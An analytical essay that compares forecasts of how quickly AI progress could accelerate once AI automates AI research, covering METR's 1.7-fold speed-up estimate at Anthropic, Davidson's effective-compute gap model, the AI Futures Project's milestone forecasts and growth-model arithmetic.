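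Epoch AI has evidence that fits the first half of this account. The three measures on which it found an acceleration in 2024 concentrate on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. On another test, which gives models no external tools and which developers have not focused on in such training, progress did not speed up. (Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it could have missed a change.)

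A change in which company leads can also change an industry's growth trend by itself. Todd gives the example of revenue, where OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew faster, rising 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

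If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's faster pace comes from a one-off change in method, AI's help may still be small, and the top row of the table is the best guide. METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, supports this argument because for most of it OpenAI had reasoning models and was improving at its new pace, while Anthropic was still on its old trend. METR itself lists an unusually slow earlier period as one reason the true acceleration could be smaller.

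METR partly agrees, since it also attributes much of the change in late 2025 to causes other than AI. But METR and nostalgebraist disagree about what has kept the pace high since then. METR thinks AI became the main cause. That would require the gains from reinforcement learning to fade at about the same rate as AI's help grew, which is possible but would be a bit of a coincidence. OpenAI's history also shows that a single change in method can raise the pace for more than a year, so a year of fast progress at Anthropic isn't by itself evidence that AI is the cause. However, METR saw internal measurements that bear directly on the cause, which nostalgebraist did not see.

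OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily, so if AI assistance can double the pace of progress, OpenAI's trend should steepen a second time, on top of its gain from 2024. In nostalgebraist's reading, it had not yet done so. The data are too sparse and noisy to rule out a small second increase, but a second doubling should soon be easy to see.

### A larger model or a faster trend

Another explanation is a one-time jump in scores from a single, unusually large model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview belonged to a new, larger class of models and scored far above the Opus models, previously the company's most capable. After such a jump, a company's later models should improve at the old rate from a higher starting point.

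METR had only a year of data, which makes it hard to tell a one-time jump from a faster trend. The recent AECI trend is about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate of about 15. A jump of 14 points followed by a year at the old rate would also add up to 29. After a second year the two would be easy to tell apart, because the jump would give a total of 44 points and the faster trend would give 58.

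Unreleased models help distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change in the rate of progress because they add data points after the jump. Mowshowitz thinks they rule out a single step at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate, because scores kept climbing faster than the old trend. He grants that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single step. Including the newest of the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to 1.9. METR likewise found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump.

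A jump and a faster trend could still have occurred together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw METR's graph with different lines through the points. A jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits the data quite well. Starting the faster slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to learn to use the new model, changes the figure to 1.69. Both estimates fall within METR's range but would lower the multiplier. If the pace has risen to 1.63 times its old rate and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the multiplier is a little under 1.5 instead of 1.7.

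METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster, which seems to count against any jump from a larger model. dprkay finds it hard not to assume such a jump, because Mythos is so much better than the Opus model that followed it. dprkay suggests that Mythos may have used about as much compute as the trend from earlier Opus models predicted, while the Opus models released after it used much less, which would partly explain its large lead over them. Among the Opus models alone, scores have recently risen even faster, by about 35 points a year. dprkay thinks this is partly catching up, because Anthropic can now train smaller models on the output of Mythos. The faster rise can't continue for long, or Opus would soon overtake the larger model.

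dprkay's best guess after trying these variations is that Anthropic's pace is now about twice the old one, but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. Whether the pace is still rising matters more for the gap than the exact size of the acceleration. If it went from 1 to 1.5 to 2 times the old pace within about a year, it is still rising, as compounding requires, and the lower rows of the table are the better guide. But the error bars are large, and dprkay acknowledges that the whole pattern could be noise that happens to match what people expected. The scores of the next few models will be better evidence than further analysis of the same data.

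It is also unclear how long AI's help can keep growing at its recent rate. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's assessment named hiring as the biggest cause of the speed-up or one of the two biggest, and experienced researchers are hard to find. Using AI is also becoming expensive. dprkay cites an OpenAI graph in which daily token spending by a researcher at the company's 90th percentile doubled to $7,500 between 10 July and 15 August 2026. Even if the true cost is only a tenth of that, one such researcher would be using more than $700,000 worth of computing a day within a year if the cost kept doubling every five weeks.

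## Estimating the gap in training compute

Davidson's 2023 report was the first detailed attempt to estimate how far AI still has to go and convert that distance into years. Measurements of AI's help with research do not show this distance. The report assumes that an AI's abilities depend on the effective compute used to train it, so it measures the distance as an *effective FLOP gap*, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.) Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much, but he finds anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

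### Sizing the distance

Davidson built on "Bio Anchors", a 2020 report in which Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of the time. Her main method was to guess how much computation the human brain does, allow for machine-learning algorithms being less efficient, and estimate how much training a system of that size would need if it had to plan over seconds, weeks or years. Her median estimate was about 10^35 operations. Davidson raised this to 10^36 because he thought AGI would be harder to build than the AI Cotra had in mind.

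The brain comparison is loose. Cotra judged algorithms to be about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays David Schneider-Joseph's objection that most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020.

For the gap, Cotra's figure matters mainly as an upper limit. The largest training run when Davidson wrote had used about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly 12 orders of magnitude below 10^36. He thought that even 300 times more would not produce AI that could do 20% of tasks, so the gap could be at most about nine orders. To narrow it further he used several kinds of evidence, which *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of his research, weights from 1 to 5:

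| Evidence | Suggested gap, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Some kinds of task need far more training than others | About 5 | 4 |
| How fast ability rises with training in one kind of task | About 5 | 3 |
| Brain size and ability in different animals | About 3 | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ among people | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Some tasks may need training on much longer stretches of work | More than 5 | 2 |
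| Automating only part of a job is difficult | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

The estimate from IQ is indirect. Among people, a brain that is 10% larger goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase in size takes about 24 such steps, which would add roughly 110 points. Davidson thought this would be enough to cross the gap, from an IQ of 45 to one of 155. A model ten times larger would normally train on ten times as much data too, so it would need 100 times the computation, or two orders of magnitude more. But nobody has a brain ten times the normal size, and computers don't acquire abilities in the order people do. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. For these reasons, Davidson raised the estimate to between two and three orders of magnitude.

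Language model benchmark scores suggest a larger gap. Extrapolating scores from OpenAI's GPT series implied that the models would master some benchmarks with four or five orders of magnitude less training compute than others. Davidson reduced this to three orders of magnitude because training methods had improved, then added two because jobs vary more than language tests do.

The difficulty of partial automation, however, narrows the gap. Suppose there are 100 small tasks, every job needs 90 of them, and rearranging a job around AI is worthwhile only once AI can do 80 of the 90. AI would then do almost nothing in any job until shortly before it could do nearly all of every job. The 20% and 100% thresholds would therefore be close together, even if the small tasks differed greatly in difficulty.

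Davidson's estimate also depends on how hard AGI is to build. If training it took only 10^30 operations, his best guess for the gap would be two or three orders of magnitude, compared with five or six if training took 10^38 or more.

### From distance to years

According to Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, the computation used in the largest training runs had grown by about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year over the previous decade. Of that, 0.5 orders came from higher spending and 0.1 from cheaper computing. Better algorithms added another 0.4, for a total of one order of magnitude a year. At that rate, four orders of magnitude would take four years.

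The slides then adjust the rate for what might happen during the crossing. Spending can't keep growing so fast, so its contribution falls to 0.3. AI's help doubles the contributions of cheaper computing and better algorithms, to 0.2 and 0.8. The total becomes 1.3 orders a year, which would cover a gap of four orders in about three years. Other combinations give very different answers:

| Gap, in orders of magnitude | 0.5 a year | 1 a year | 1.3 a year | 2 a year |
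|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 1 year | 9 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4 years | 2 years | 18 months | 1 year |
| 4 | 8 years | 4 years | 3.1 years | 2 years |
| 8 | 16 years | 8 years | 6.2 years | 4 years |

The estimates range from six months, which the slides treat as the aggressive case, to sixteen years, the conservative case. Uncertainty about the distance, which varies by a factor of eight, contributes more to this range than uncertainty about the speed, which varies by a factor of four.

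Davidson's full model replaces the constant rate with a simulation. At each step, the size of the largest training run determines how many tasks AI can automate. Automation speeds up research on chips and algorithms and grows the economy, so the next training run is bigger. Once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" and spending rises faster.

If AI automates a share *x* of research tasks, the model multiplies the amount of research done by

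at least 1 / (1 − *x*), and at most 1 / (1 − *x*)³

The lower figure comes from people moving to the remaining tasks. At *x* = 50%, each of those tasks gets twice as many people, so research doubles. The higher figure applies when AI also does unlimited work on its own half. Research then increases eightfold, but no further, because the human half becomes the bottleneck. Davidson guessed the strength of that bottleneck from economic evidence that he considers only weakly relevant.

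With Davidson's best guesses for every input, the simulated crossing takes about 12 years without AI's help and five with it. He then ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible, and the median fell to about three years. The median is lower partly because he discarded combinations in which AI could already have automated a noticeable share of the economy, which reduced the typical gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. It is also lower because the simulations allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work. The crossing took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

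The simulation's result of three years is close to the simple sum's four partly by accident. The simulation assumes that algorithms double in efficiency only every 2.5 years, or 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, instead of the 0.4 in the slides. This cautious assumption offsets much of the gain from AI's help.

Davidson adjusted the simulation's results. He added about ten percentage points to the chance that the crossing would take less than a year, mostly because of possible jumps in ability, and made the typical crossing about 30% longer to allow for delays in putting AI to use. His median stayed at three years, and he gave a 10% chance that the crossing would take more than twenty.

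### How much the estimate can bear

Davidson can avoid his arbitrary 20% starting point by describing the world at various times before full automation. In the median simulation, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, every 1.2 years when it is two years away, and about every ten weeks when it is one year away. Moving the start from 20% to 10% or 30% would change the length of the gap, but most of the acceleration would still come in the last two years.

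The size of the gap is harder to defend. Scott Alexander's review in Astral Codex Ten describes it as the product of "a lot of hand-wavy considerations". In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one of Davidson's reviewers compares cognitive work to a landscape in which height is the difficulty of a task for AI and area is its economic value. As AI improves, water rises over the land. The relevant distance is between the low ground and the highest peak, so evidence about a single skill doesn't measure it. For example, Davidson had calculated that going from an intermediate amateur to the best player at Go takes one to three orders of magnitude more training, but this doesn't show how much harder other work is than Go.

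The reviewer also objects to how Davidson combined his evidence. Comparisons of brain size leave out the tasks at which computers are unusually bad, so they give only a minimum for the gap. If one method gives a minimum of two orders of magnitude and another a minimum of five, the gap is at least five, not something in between. Differences between kinds of training might widen it further. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, was about the same size as OpenAI's first GPT model but took roughly 20,000 times as much computation to train. The reviewer suggests that if useful work includes tasks that need each kind of training, the gap could exceed eight orders of magnitude.

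This criticism seems right about averaging, and it makes four orders of magnitude look low. But the difficulty of partial automation, which Davidson weighted heavily, could still make the gap small, and nobody has measured that effect. The reviewer didn't conclude that takeoff would be slow, because new techniques might take AI "over the finish line" within a few years, in a way Davidson's model can't represent.

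That possibility is part of a broader doubt about whether effective compute can rank all abilities. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives a historical example. Machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most worked on farms, but with methods that come nowhere near automating the rest. If AI becomes able to do 20% of today's tasks in a similar way, more of the same training might not close the gap at all.

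Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* defends the approach by arguing that average scores over large collections of tasks rise smoothly with the scale of training. Narrow skills sometimes appear suddenly, but most valuable work needs many skills together. This is a good reason to expect steady progress through the middle of the range. It is a weaker reason to expect it at the end, because the average can be high long before AI can do the last few tasks.

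Alexander also tested the model's sensitivity by changing its settings in an online version. Most changes moved the date of AGI but left a steep rise in progress around it. To remove the rise, he had to assume that extra researchers working at the same time add almost nothing, or that the tasks AI can't do hold back all the others. The model's own "conservative" settings also removed it. The framework therefore supports the claim that progress will accelerate near AGI more strongly than it supports any particular number of years.

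### What has changed since 2023

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in early 2026, reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it grew 10.7-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. Their forecasts for spending and the price of computing were close. Their clearest error was about algorithms, which they expected to become 30% more efficient each year, when efficiency tripled each year.

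Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already found the obvious improvements.

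The actual growth rate is close to the one in Davidson's slides. Each year, computation rises 3.6-fold (0.56 orders of magnitude) and efficiency rises threefold (0.48), which add up to just over one order of magnitude. Crossing four orders of magnitude at that rate would take 3.9 years, compared with 7.2 at the rate Cotra and Davidson expected. The 3.9-year estimate excludes any speed-up from AI's help beyond what the data already include.

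In *Takeoff speeds update*, Crox (2025) put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model and estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%. In Davidson's framework, going from 1% of tasks to 20% takes two orders of magnitude more compute, and reaching 100% takes another four. Starting from 2.5%, Crox calculated that full automation would need about 2 × 10^32 operations, some 5,000 times fewer than Davidson had assumed. The new growth rates and the lower compute requirement together moved the projected date of full automation from about 2040 to about 2030.

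But Crox's central case kept Davidson's estimate of four orders of magnitude between AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate 100%. The new data corrected the estimates of when AI starts to close this gap and how quickly it does so, but the size of the gap is still Davidson's guess from 2023.

It is also unclear whether the crossing has begun. In Crox's central scenario, AI can automate 20% of AI research by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all of it by the end of 2028. No one measures that share, but Davidson's formula gives a rough estimate. If METR is right that AI multiplies Anthropic's pace by about 1.7, that corresponds to automating between 16% and 41% of research tasks. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. A multiplier of 1.2 corresponds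 to between 6% and 17%. Both ranges are probably too low, because AI speeds up research more than it speeds up progress as a whole. The 20% threshold is therefore probably close, and Anthropic may have passed it.

Crox also expected the overall pace to change very little until AI could automate more than 80% of research. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, mostly because of AI, the acceleration started well before that point. That would make the crossing shorter than in Crox's scenario, unless the remaining tasks are unusually hard.

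Davidson's median forecast for the gap was three years in both January and June 2023. In his January forecast, a lower training requirement made a short gap more likely. With a median requirement of 10^36 operations, he gave a 25% chance of crossing the gap in under a year and a 50% chance in under three years. With 10^31, these rose to 40% and 70%. Crox's figure is much closer to 10^31, so anyone who accepts it and otherwise shares Davidson's assumptions should expect a gap shorter than three years.

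Davidson has since turned to software. In a September 2023 talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, he guessed that software had produced about half of AI progress over the previous five years, and that software might improve ten times as fast once AI could fully automate AI research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that such feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The 2023 simulations needed growth in spending and chips to cross much of the gap, whereas this later work is about how far AI could get by improving software alone.

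According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's original model used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an automated coder. This method relies on data about what AI can do instead of comparisons with brains, but it covers only the gap to a system that can replace a company's programmers.

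## Estimating the gap from one milestone to the next

A forecaster can also divide the gap at milestones and estimate how much research separates each one from the next. The AI Futures Project did this for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025, in which AI goes from automating all of a company's coding to superintelligence within a year. In the forecast behind the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long each step would take people working without AI, assuming a fixed supply of researchers and chips and no larger training runs. They then divided each estimate by the progress multiplier they expected during that step.

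| Step | Time for people alone (median) | 80% range | Progress multiplier, start to end | Time with AI's help (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 4 years | 1.5 to 10 years | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

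People alone would need 118 years by these medians. With AI's help, the median for the whole crossing was about one year. (This is more than the last column adds up to, because a step can take far longer than its median but only a few months less.)

Take the step from superhuman coder to SAR. It covers four years of human progress, and the multiplier rises exponentially from 5 to 25 as the work gets done. Adding up the time for each small piece of progress gives

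*T* = (4 / 5) × (1 − 1/5) / ln 5 ≈ 0.4 years

The step would take about 10 months at a constant multiplier of 5 and about 2 months at 25, so five months is a reasonable figure in between. The published median is slightly lower because Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a SAR, in which case the step takes no time. The same calculation reproduces their results for the other two steps.

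The arithmetic is sound, so the forecast is as good as its inputs. Kokotajlo and Lifland arrived at the four years by imagining what a superhuman coder might lack. It might need only new training exercises, which people could build in about two years. If the exercises used much more computing power, or if AI needed a scientific advance such as learning from less data, they guessed about five years in either case. They later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

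### Beyond the best human researcher

The step from SAR to a superintelligent researcher starts at the limit of human ability, so no one can estimate how long it will take by looking at people. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore defined it as twice the step from an AI that matches the median researcher at an AI company to a SAR. To convert this into years, they assumed that each time the total amount of research done so far doubles, AI's research ability improves by the same factor.

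Suppose it takes 10 years of research to match the median researcher and another 5 to reach a SAR. The total has grown from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. A step twice as large needs that factor twice over:

15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years

If reaching a SAR took another 10 years instead of 5, the factor would be 2 and the next step would need 20 × 2² − 20 = 60 years, so doubling one guess more than triples the distance. The error carries over to the last step, which Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate at another one and a half jumps of the same size. With their multipliers unchanged, the last two steps together would take nearly two years instead of about five months. Their actual range for the first guess was 1 to 25 years, which is why the range for the next step runs from 2.3 to 380 years.

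Research ability varies enormously among people and shows no sign of levelling off near the top, so it would be a strange coincidence if the best living researcher were close to the limit. That is a sensible reason for the rule, but the rule only defines where the superintelligent researcher stands on the human scale. It is not evidence that AI would keep moving up that scale at the same rate per doubling of effort once it had no human examples to learn from.

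The multipliers come from the same scale. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, or 3.25 times from research taste alone. Applying the 3.25 gain twice gives roughly a tenfold increase, so the multiplier goes from 25 to 250.

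For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland had listed the ways it would help, such as catching bugs before an experiment runs, and multiplied the gains to get about 5.8, which they rounded down to 5. The same method gave 417 for a SAR, which they rejected as too high. Two other methods gave 26 and 24, close to the 25 they used. One started from researchers working thirty times as fast with the same chips, and the other from a survey in which five current or former employees of AI companies guessed how much faster progress would be with thirty fast copies of everyone. Kokotajlo and Lifland found the agreement surprising, but both calculations include the same factor of 2.5, taken from the survey of eight friends.

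These multipliers matter more than the distances. If the multiplier reached 25 and stayed there, the last two steps would take about four and a half years instead of less than six months.

### Early objections

Professional forecasters from FutureSearch, whom the project consulted, expected slower progress. They estimated that the step to a SAR would take 0.55 years and the next step one year. Yet they thought people alone would need only 11.5 years for that second step, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of 19. So the forecasters seem to have expected much less help from AI, with an average multiplier of around 12, compared with more than 60 for Kokotajlo and Lifland.

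Some critics appeal to Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. If a tenth of researchers' time goes to work that AI can't speed up, such as collecting data from people, research could never go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI could also choose better experiments. Even if implementing experiments takes half the time and never gets faster, progress could more than double as long as researchers learned enough from each experiment. This answers the strict version of the objection, but the forecast then depends on a very large improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

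Researchers also disagree about how much AI improves for each doubling of research effort. Kokotajlo and Lifland's central case implies that AI's value as a researcher doubles about four times for each doubling of effort. Davidson's estimate was two doublings in 2022 and 1.2 by 2025. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argued that, accounting for the need for experiments and data, the number is probably near or below one, so AI working on its own software would improve its efficiency less than tenfold.

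In reply, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that such estimates mostly measure how much less compute new algorithms need to match old results, and miss abilities that the old algorithms could never have reached. They write that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without becoming as good as the top programs. The omission is real, but they admit that these gains are harder to measure, so their higher number remains a judgement.

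### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the project replaced this chain of steps with a simulation, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The simulation tracks computing power, human labour and AI labour together, so a growing supply of chips can now shorten the gap between milestones. Once AI has automated coding, the main variable is research taste.

Better taste gets more progress from each experiment, but good ideas also become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of AI's capability takes less time than the last, even with no more chips and no further gains in coding. If it doesn't, the intelligence explosion fizzles out until the company can add computing power. Further improvements in coding matter less and less because the company has a limited supply of chips for experiments.

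The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, mainly because it assumed AI would speed up research less beforehand. The later dates got the most attention, but the expected gap between an automated coder and superintelligence also became longer. Eight months earlier, the median for nearly the same gap had been about one year. With Lifland's settings, the new model gave a 26% chance that the gap would be under a year and a 43% chance that it would be under three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo called the model the best available but trusted it less on takeoff than on timelines.

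In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, one of the forecasters said he was eager for good real-world data on how much AI speeds up research before full automation, to compare with the model's predictions. The first available data measured other quantities, such as benchmark scores. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that these had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the scenario's one-year takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This lengthens the gap by half, but it assumes that a lag measured before the takeoff would persist throughout it.

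Faster progress in coding agents soon moved the forecasts earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August, it was November 2027, and his median for a SAR was around the end of 2028. The difference between two medians is only a rough guide to the gap, but it suggests that he expected about a year between the automated coder and the SAR, compared with four or five months in *AI 2027*. The August update also gave very fast takeoffs a lower probability, because it accounted for the time needed to train a new model before a software improvement can take effect.

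### The November 2026 update

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 gave the forecasters the data they had wanted. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derived a progress multiplier of 1.7 from it. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given a chance of under 4% that the multiplier would be that high by November. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese press report on the update, the project reconstructed the path of *AI 2027* and found that it would have reached 1.7 only around April 2027. If the estimate is right, the real speed-up came about five months earlier than in a scenario that many people had considered extreme.

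The forecasters then tried several simple ways of estimating when a SAR would arrive:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
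| Use a toy model by Davidson, assuming a software-driven explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Most of these dates fall within about a year of each other, but they are not independent. Several rely on data from the same company over the same short period, and some use the same staff reports. The straight-line method also makes a large assumption that taste will keep improving at its recent pace. That pace is already well above the historical one, so the method gives a date in 2027 even with no further acceleration.

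The filtered model gives the earliest date because of which simulated futures it keeps. The forecasters left the model itself unchanged and discarded every run that did not match METR's finding. In the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher at an AI company by September 2026, so a SAR was close. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because the speed-up had grown even faster in the typical surviving run than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

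Filtering is right if the model is sound and the world happens to be following one of its rarer paths. But a result that was very unlikely under the model is also evidence against the model. Suppose somebody was 80% confident in the model beforehand, and thought a speed-up this large had a 30% chance if the model was wrong. Since the chance under the model was 4%, seeing the speed-up should reduce their confidence to about 35%. These numbers are only an illustration, but with almost any similar ones, the person should now doubt the model that produces the February date.

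It also matters how the model was wrong. AI may be closer to a SAR than the forecasters thought, in which case the remaining time to a SAR should be shorter. Or AI that is good at coding but poor at choosing experiments may help more than they thought. In that case the speed-up would have come early without bringing a SAR much closer, and it could level off until AI gets better at choosing experiments. The forecasters considered changing the model's settings and its structure, but reached no firm conclusion about which would fix it.

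Naam's comparison with company records somewhat supports the second possibility. At 80% reliability, the tasks AI could complete in the *AI 2027* scenario were over 110 times as long as those it completes in real work at OpenAI and Google. If that comparison and METR's estimate are both roughly right, AI is speeding up research more than the scenario predicted but can do much less on its own.

It is also possible that the model did not fail, because the figure of 1.7 depends on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration came from AI. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks extra computing power for experiments may explain about as much of the acceleration as AI's help does. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become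 more productive.

Tadepalli also tests the large speed-ups that staff report by working out what they would imply. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of about 1.3, and accepts that this is too low for AI's total contribution because the comparison is with an older model, not with having no AI. The result still makes a factor of seven hard to believe.

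### From AI research to everything else

In the November update, every author now expected a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave TED-AI, which outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, between a 35% and 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Together these forecasts imply a very short gap between the two milestones. For example, someone who gave a SAR a 75% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance would think that, if the SAR did arrive that year, TED-AI had a two-thirds chance of following by the end of it.

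Tadepalli objects mainly to this last stretch. METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research, and its findings have no bearing on whether an AI that excels at research will soon excel at everything else. People who expect a long gap often think the delay will come at this stage, because AI would need data from fields where data are slow to collect and success is hard to judge. METR's assessment gives them no reason to change their minds.

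The project's nearest answer comes from 2025, when Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that AI research draws on a broad range of abilities, so much of an AI's skill at it should carry over to other work. They guessed that generalising to all cognitive tasks would take only about half as much progress as going from a SAR to a superintelligent researcher. The argument is plausible for work that resembles research, such as engineering or data analysis, but less convincing for work where an AI has to learn from patients, customers or courts. The December model did not resolve the question either, because its translation from research skill to general ability was very rough.

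Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the update but puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He points out that when growth is exponential, small changes in how quickly it accelerates greatly change when things happen.

### How the choice of curve sets the answer

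A recent economics paper makes it easy to see how large those differences can be. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies how long two rival countries could keep up an agreement to pause AI development. As a starting point, the paper needs a picture of development at full speed. Capability is an index that runs from 0 at the automated coder to 1 at TED-AI, and it advances according to a formula that amounts to

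monthly progress = starting pace × 10^*F* × 2^(*t*/12)

Here *F* is the index and *t* is the number of months since the automated coder milestone. The factor 10^*F* makes research ten times as productive by the time AI reaches TED-AI. The last factor accounts for growth in computing power, which doubles every six months, but quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research. In this scenario, AI takes 18 months to get from the automated coder to TED-AI, with about 15 months spent on the first half of the gap and about three on the second.

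The striking finish follows from the assumptions. Gan took the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and chose the starting pace to fit, which comes to about 1.2% of the distance per month. Keeping that pace and changing only the tenfold rise gives very different results:

| Rise in research productivity by TED-AI | Whole crossing | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 months | 9 months |
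| Tenfold (Gan's assumption) | 18 months | 3 months |
| Hundredfold | 12 months | Less than 1 month |

AI progress starts at the same speed in all three cases, and an observer would have trouble telling them apart for the first few months. After six months, AI would have covered about 9% of the gap in the first case and 11% in the third.

Gan says the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates, and repeats the main results for a 36-month crossing. Citing the paper as independent support for an 18-month takeoff would count the AI Futures Project's judgement twice. The midpoint also depends on how the index is built, since nobody has defined what an AI with a score of 0.5 can do.

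## Whether AI-driven progress keeps accelerating

Gan assumed that research would become ten times as productive on the way to TED-AI. A gain like that depends on AI's ability to do research growing faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

### A model of AI improving AI

Economists study this balance with the semi-endogenous growth model, which most recent estimates of a short gap also use. Research improves technology, but the improvement stays steady only if the amount of research keeps growing. This fits the twentieth century, when the number of researchers grew exponentially and economic growth stayed roughly constant. For AI software, meaning everything that makes AI better apart from more computing power, the model is

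growth rate of software = *c* × *E*^λ / *A*^β

Here *A* is the level of software, *E* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, the speedup is smaller because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

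While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as good gets twice as much research out of the same chips. Substituting *A* for *E* gives

growth rate of software ∝ *A*^(λ − β)

So growth speeds up as software improves if *r* = λ/β is above 1. Eth and Davidson describe *r* as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If *r* is exactly 1, software grows exponentially, and if it is lower, each doubling takes longer than the last.

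Take a company with 1,000 AI researchers, a fixed number of chips and a λ of 1. Its first doubling of software takes 30 days. Each later doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, which is 1.78 times as much if *r* is 1.2 and 2.38 times as much if *r* is 0.8. But the company also has twice as many AI researchers each time:

| Round | AI researchers | Researcher-months needed, *r* = 1.2 | Time | Researcher-months needed, *r* = 0.8 | Time |
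|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30 days | 1,000 | 30 days |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,780 | 27 days | 2,380 | 36 days |
| 3 | 4,000 | 3,170 | 24 days | 5,660 | 42 days |

After three rounds the software is eight times as good, which takes about 80 days if *r* is 1.2 and 108 days if it is 0.8. The two cases would be hard to tell apart at first, but the difference grows with time. A thousandfold improvement takes ten rounds, or about six months if *r* is 1.2 and two years if it is 0.8.

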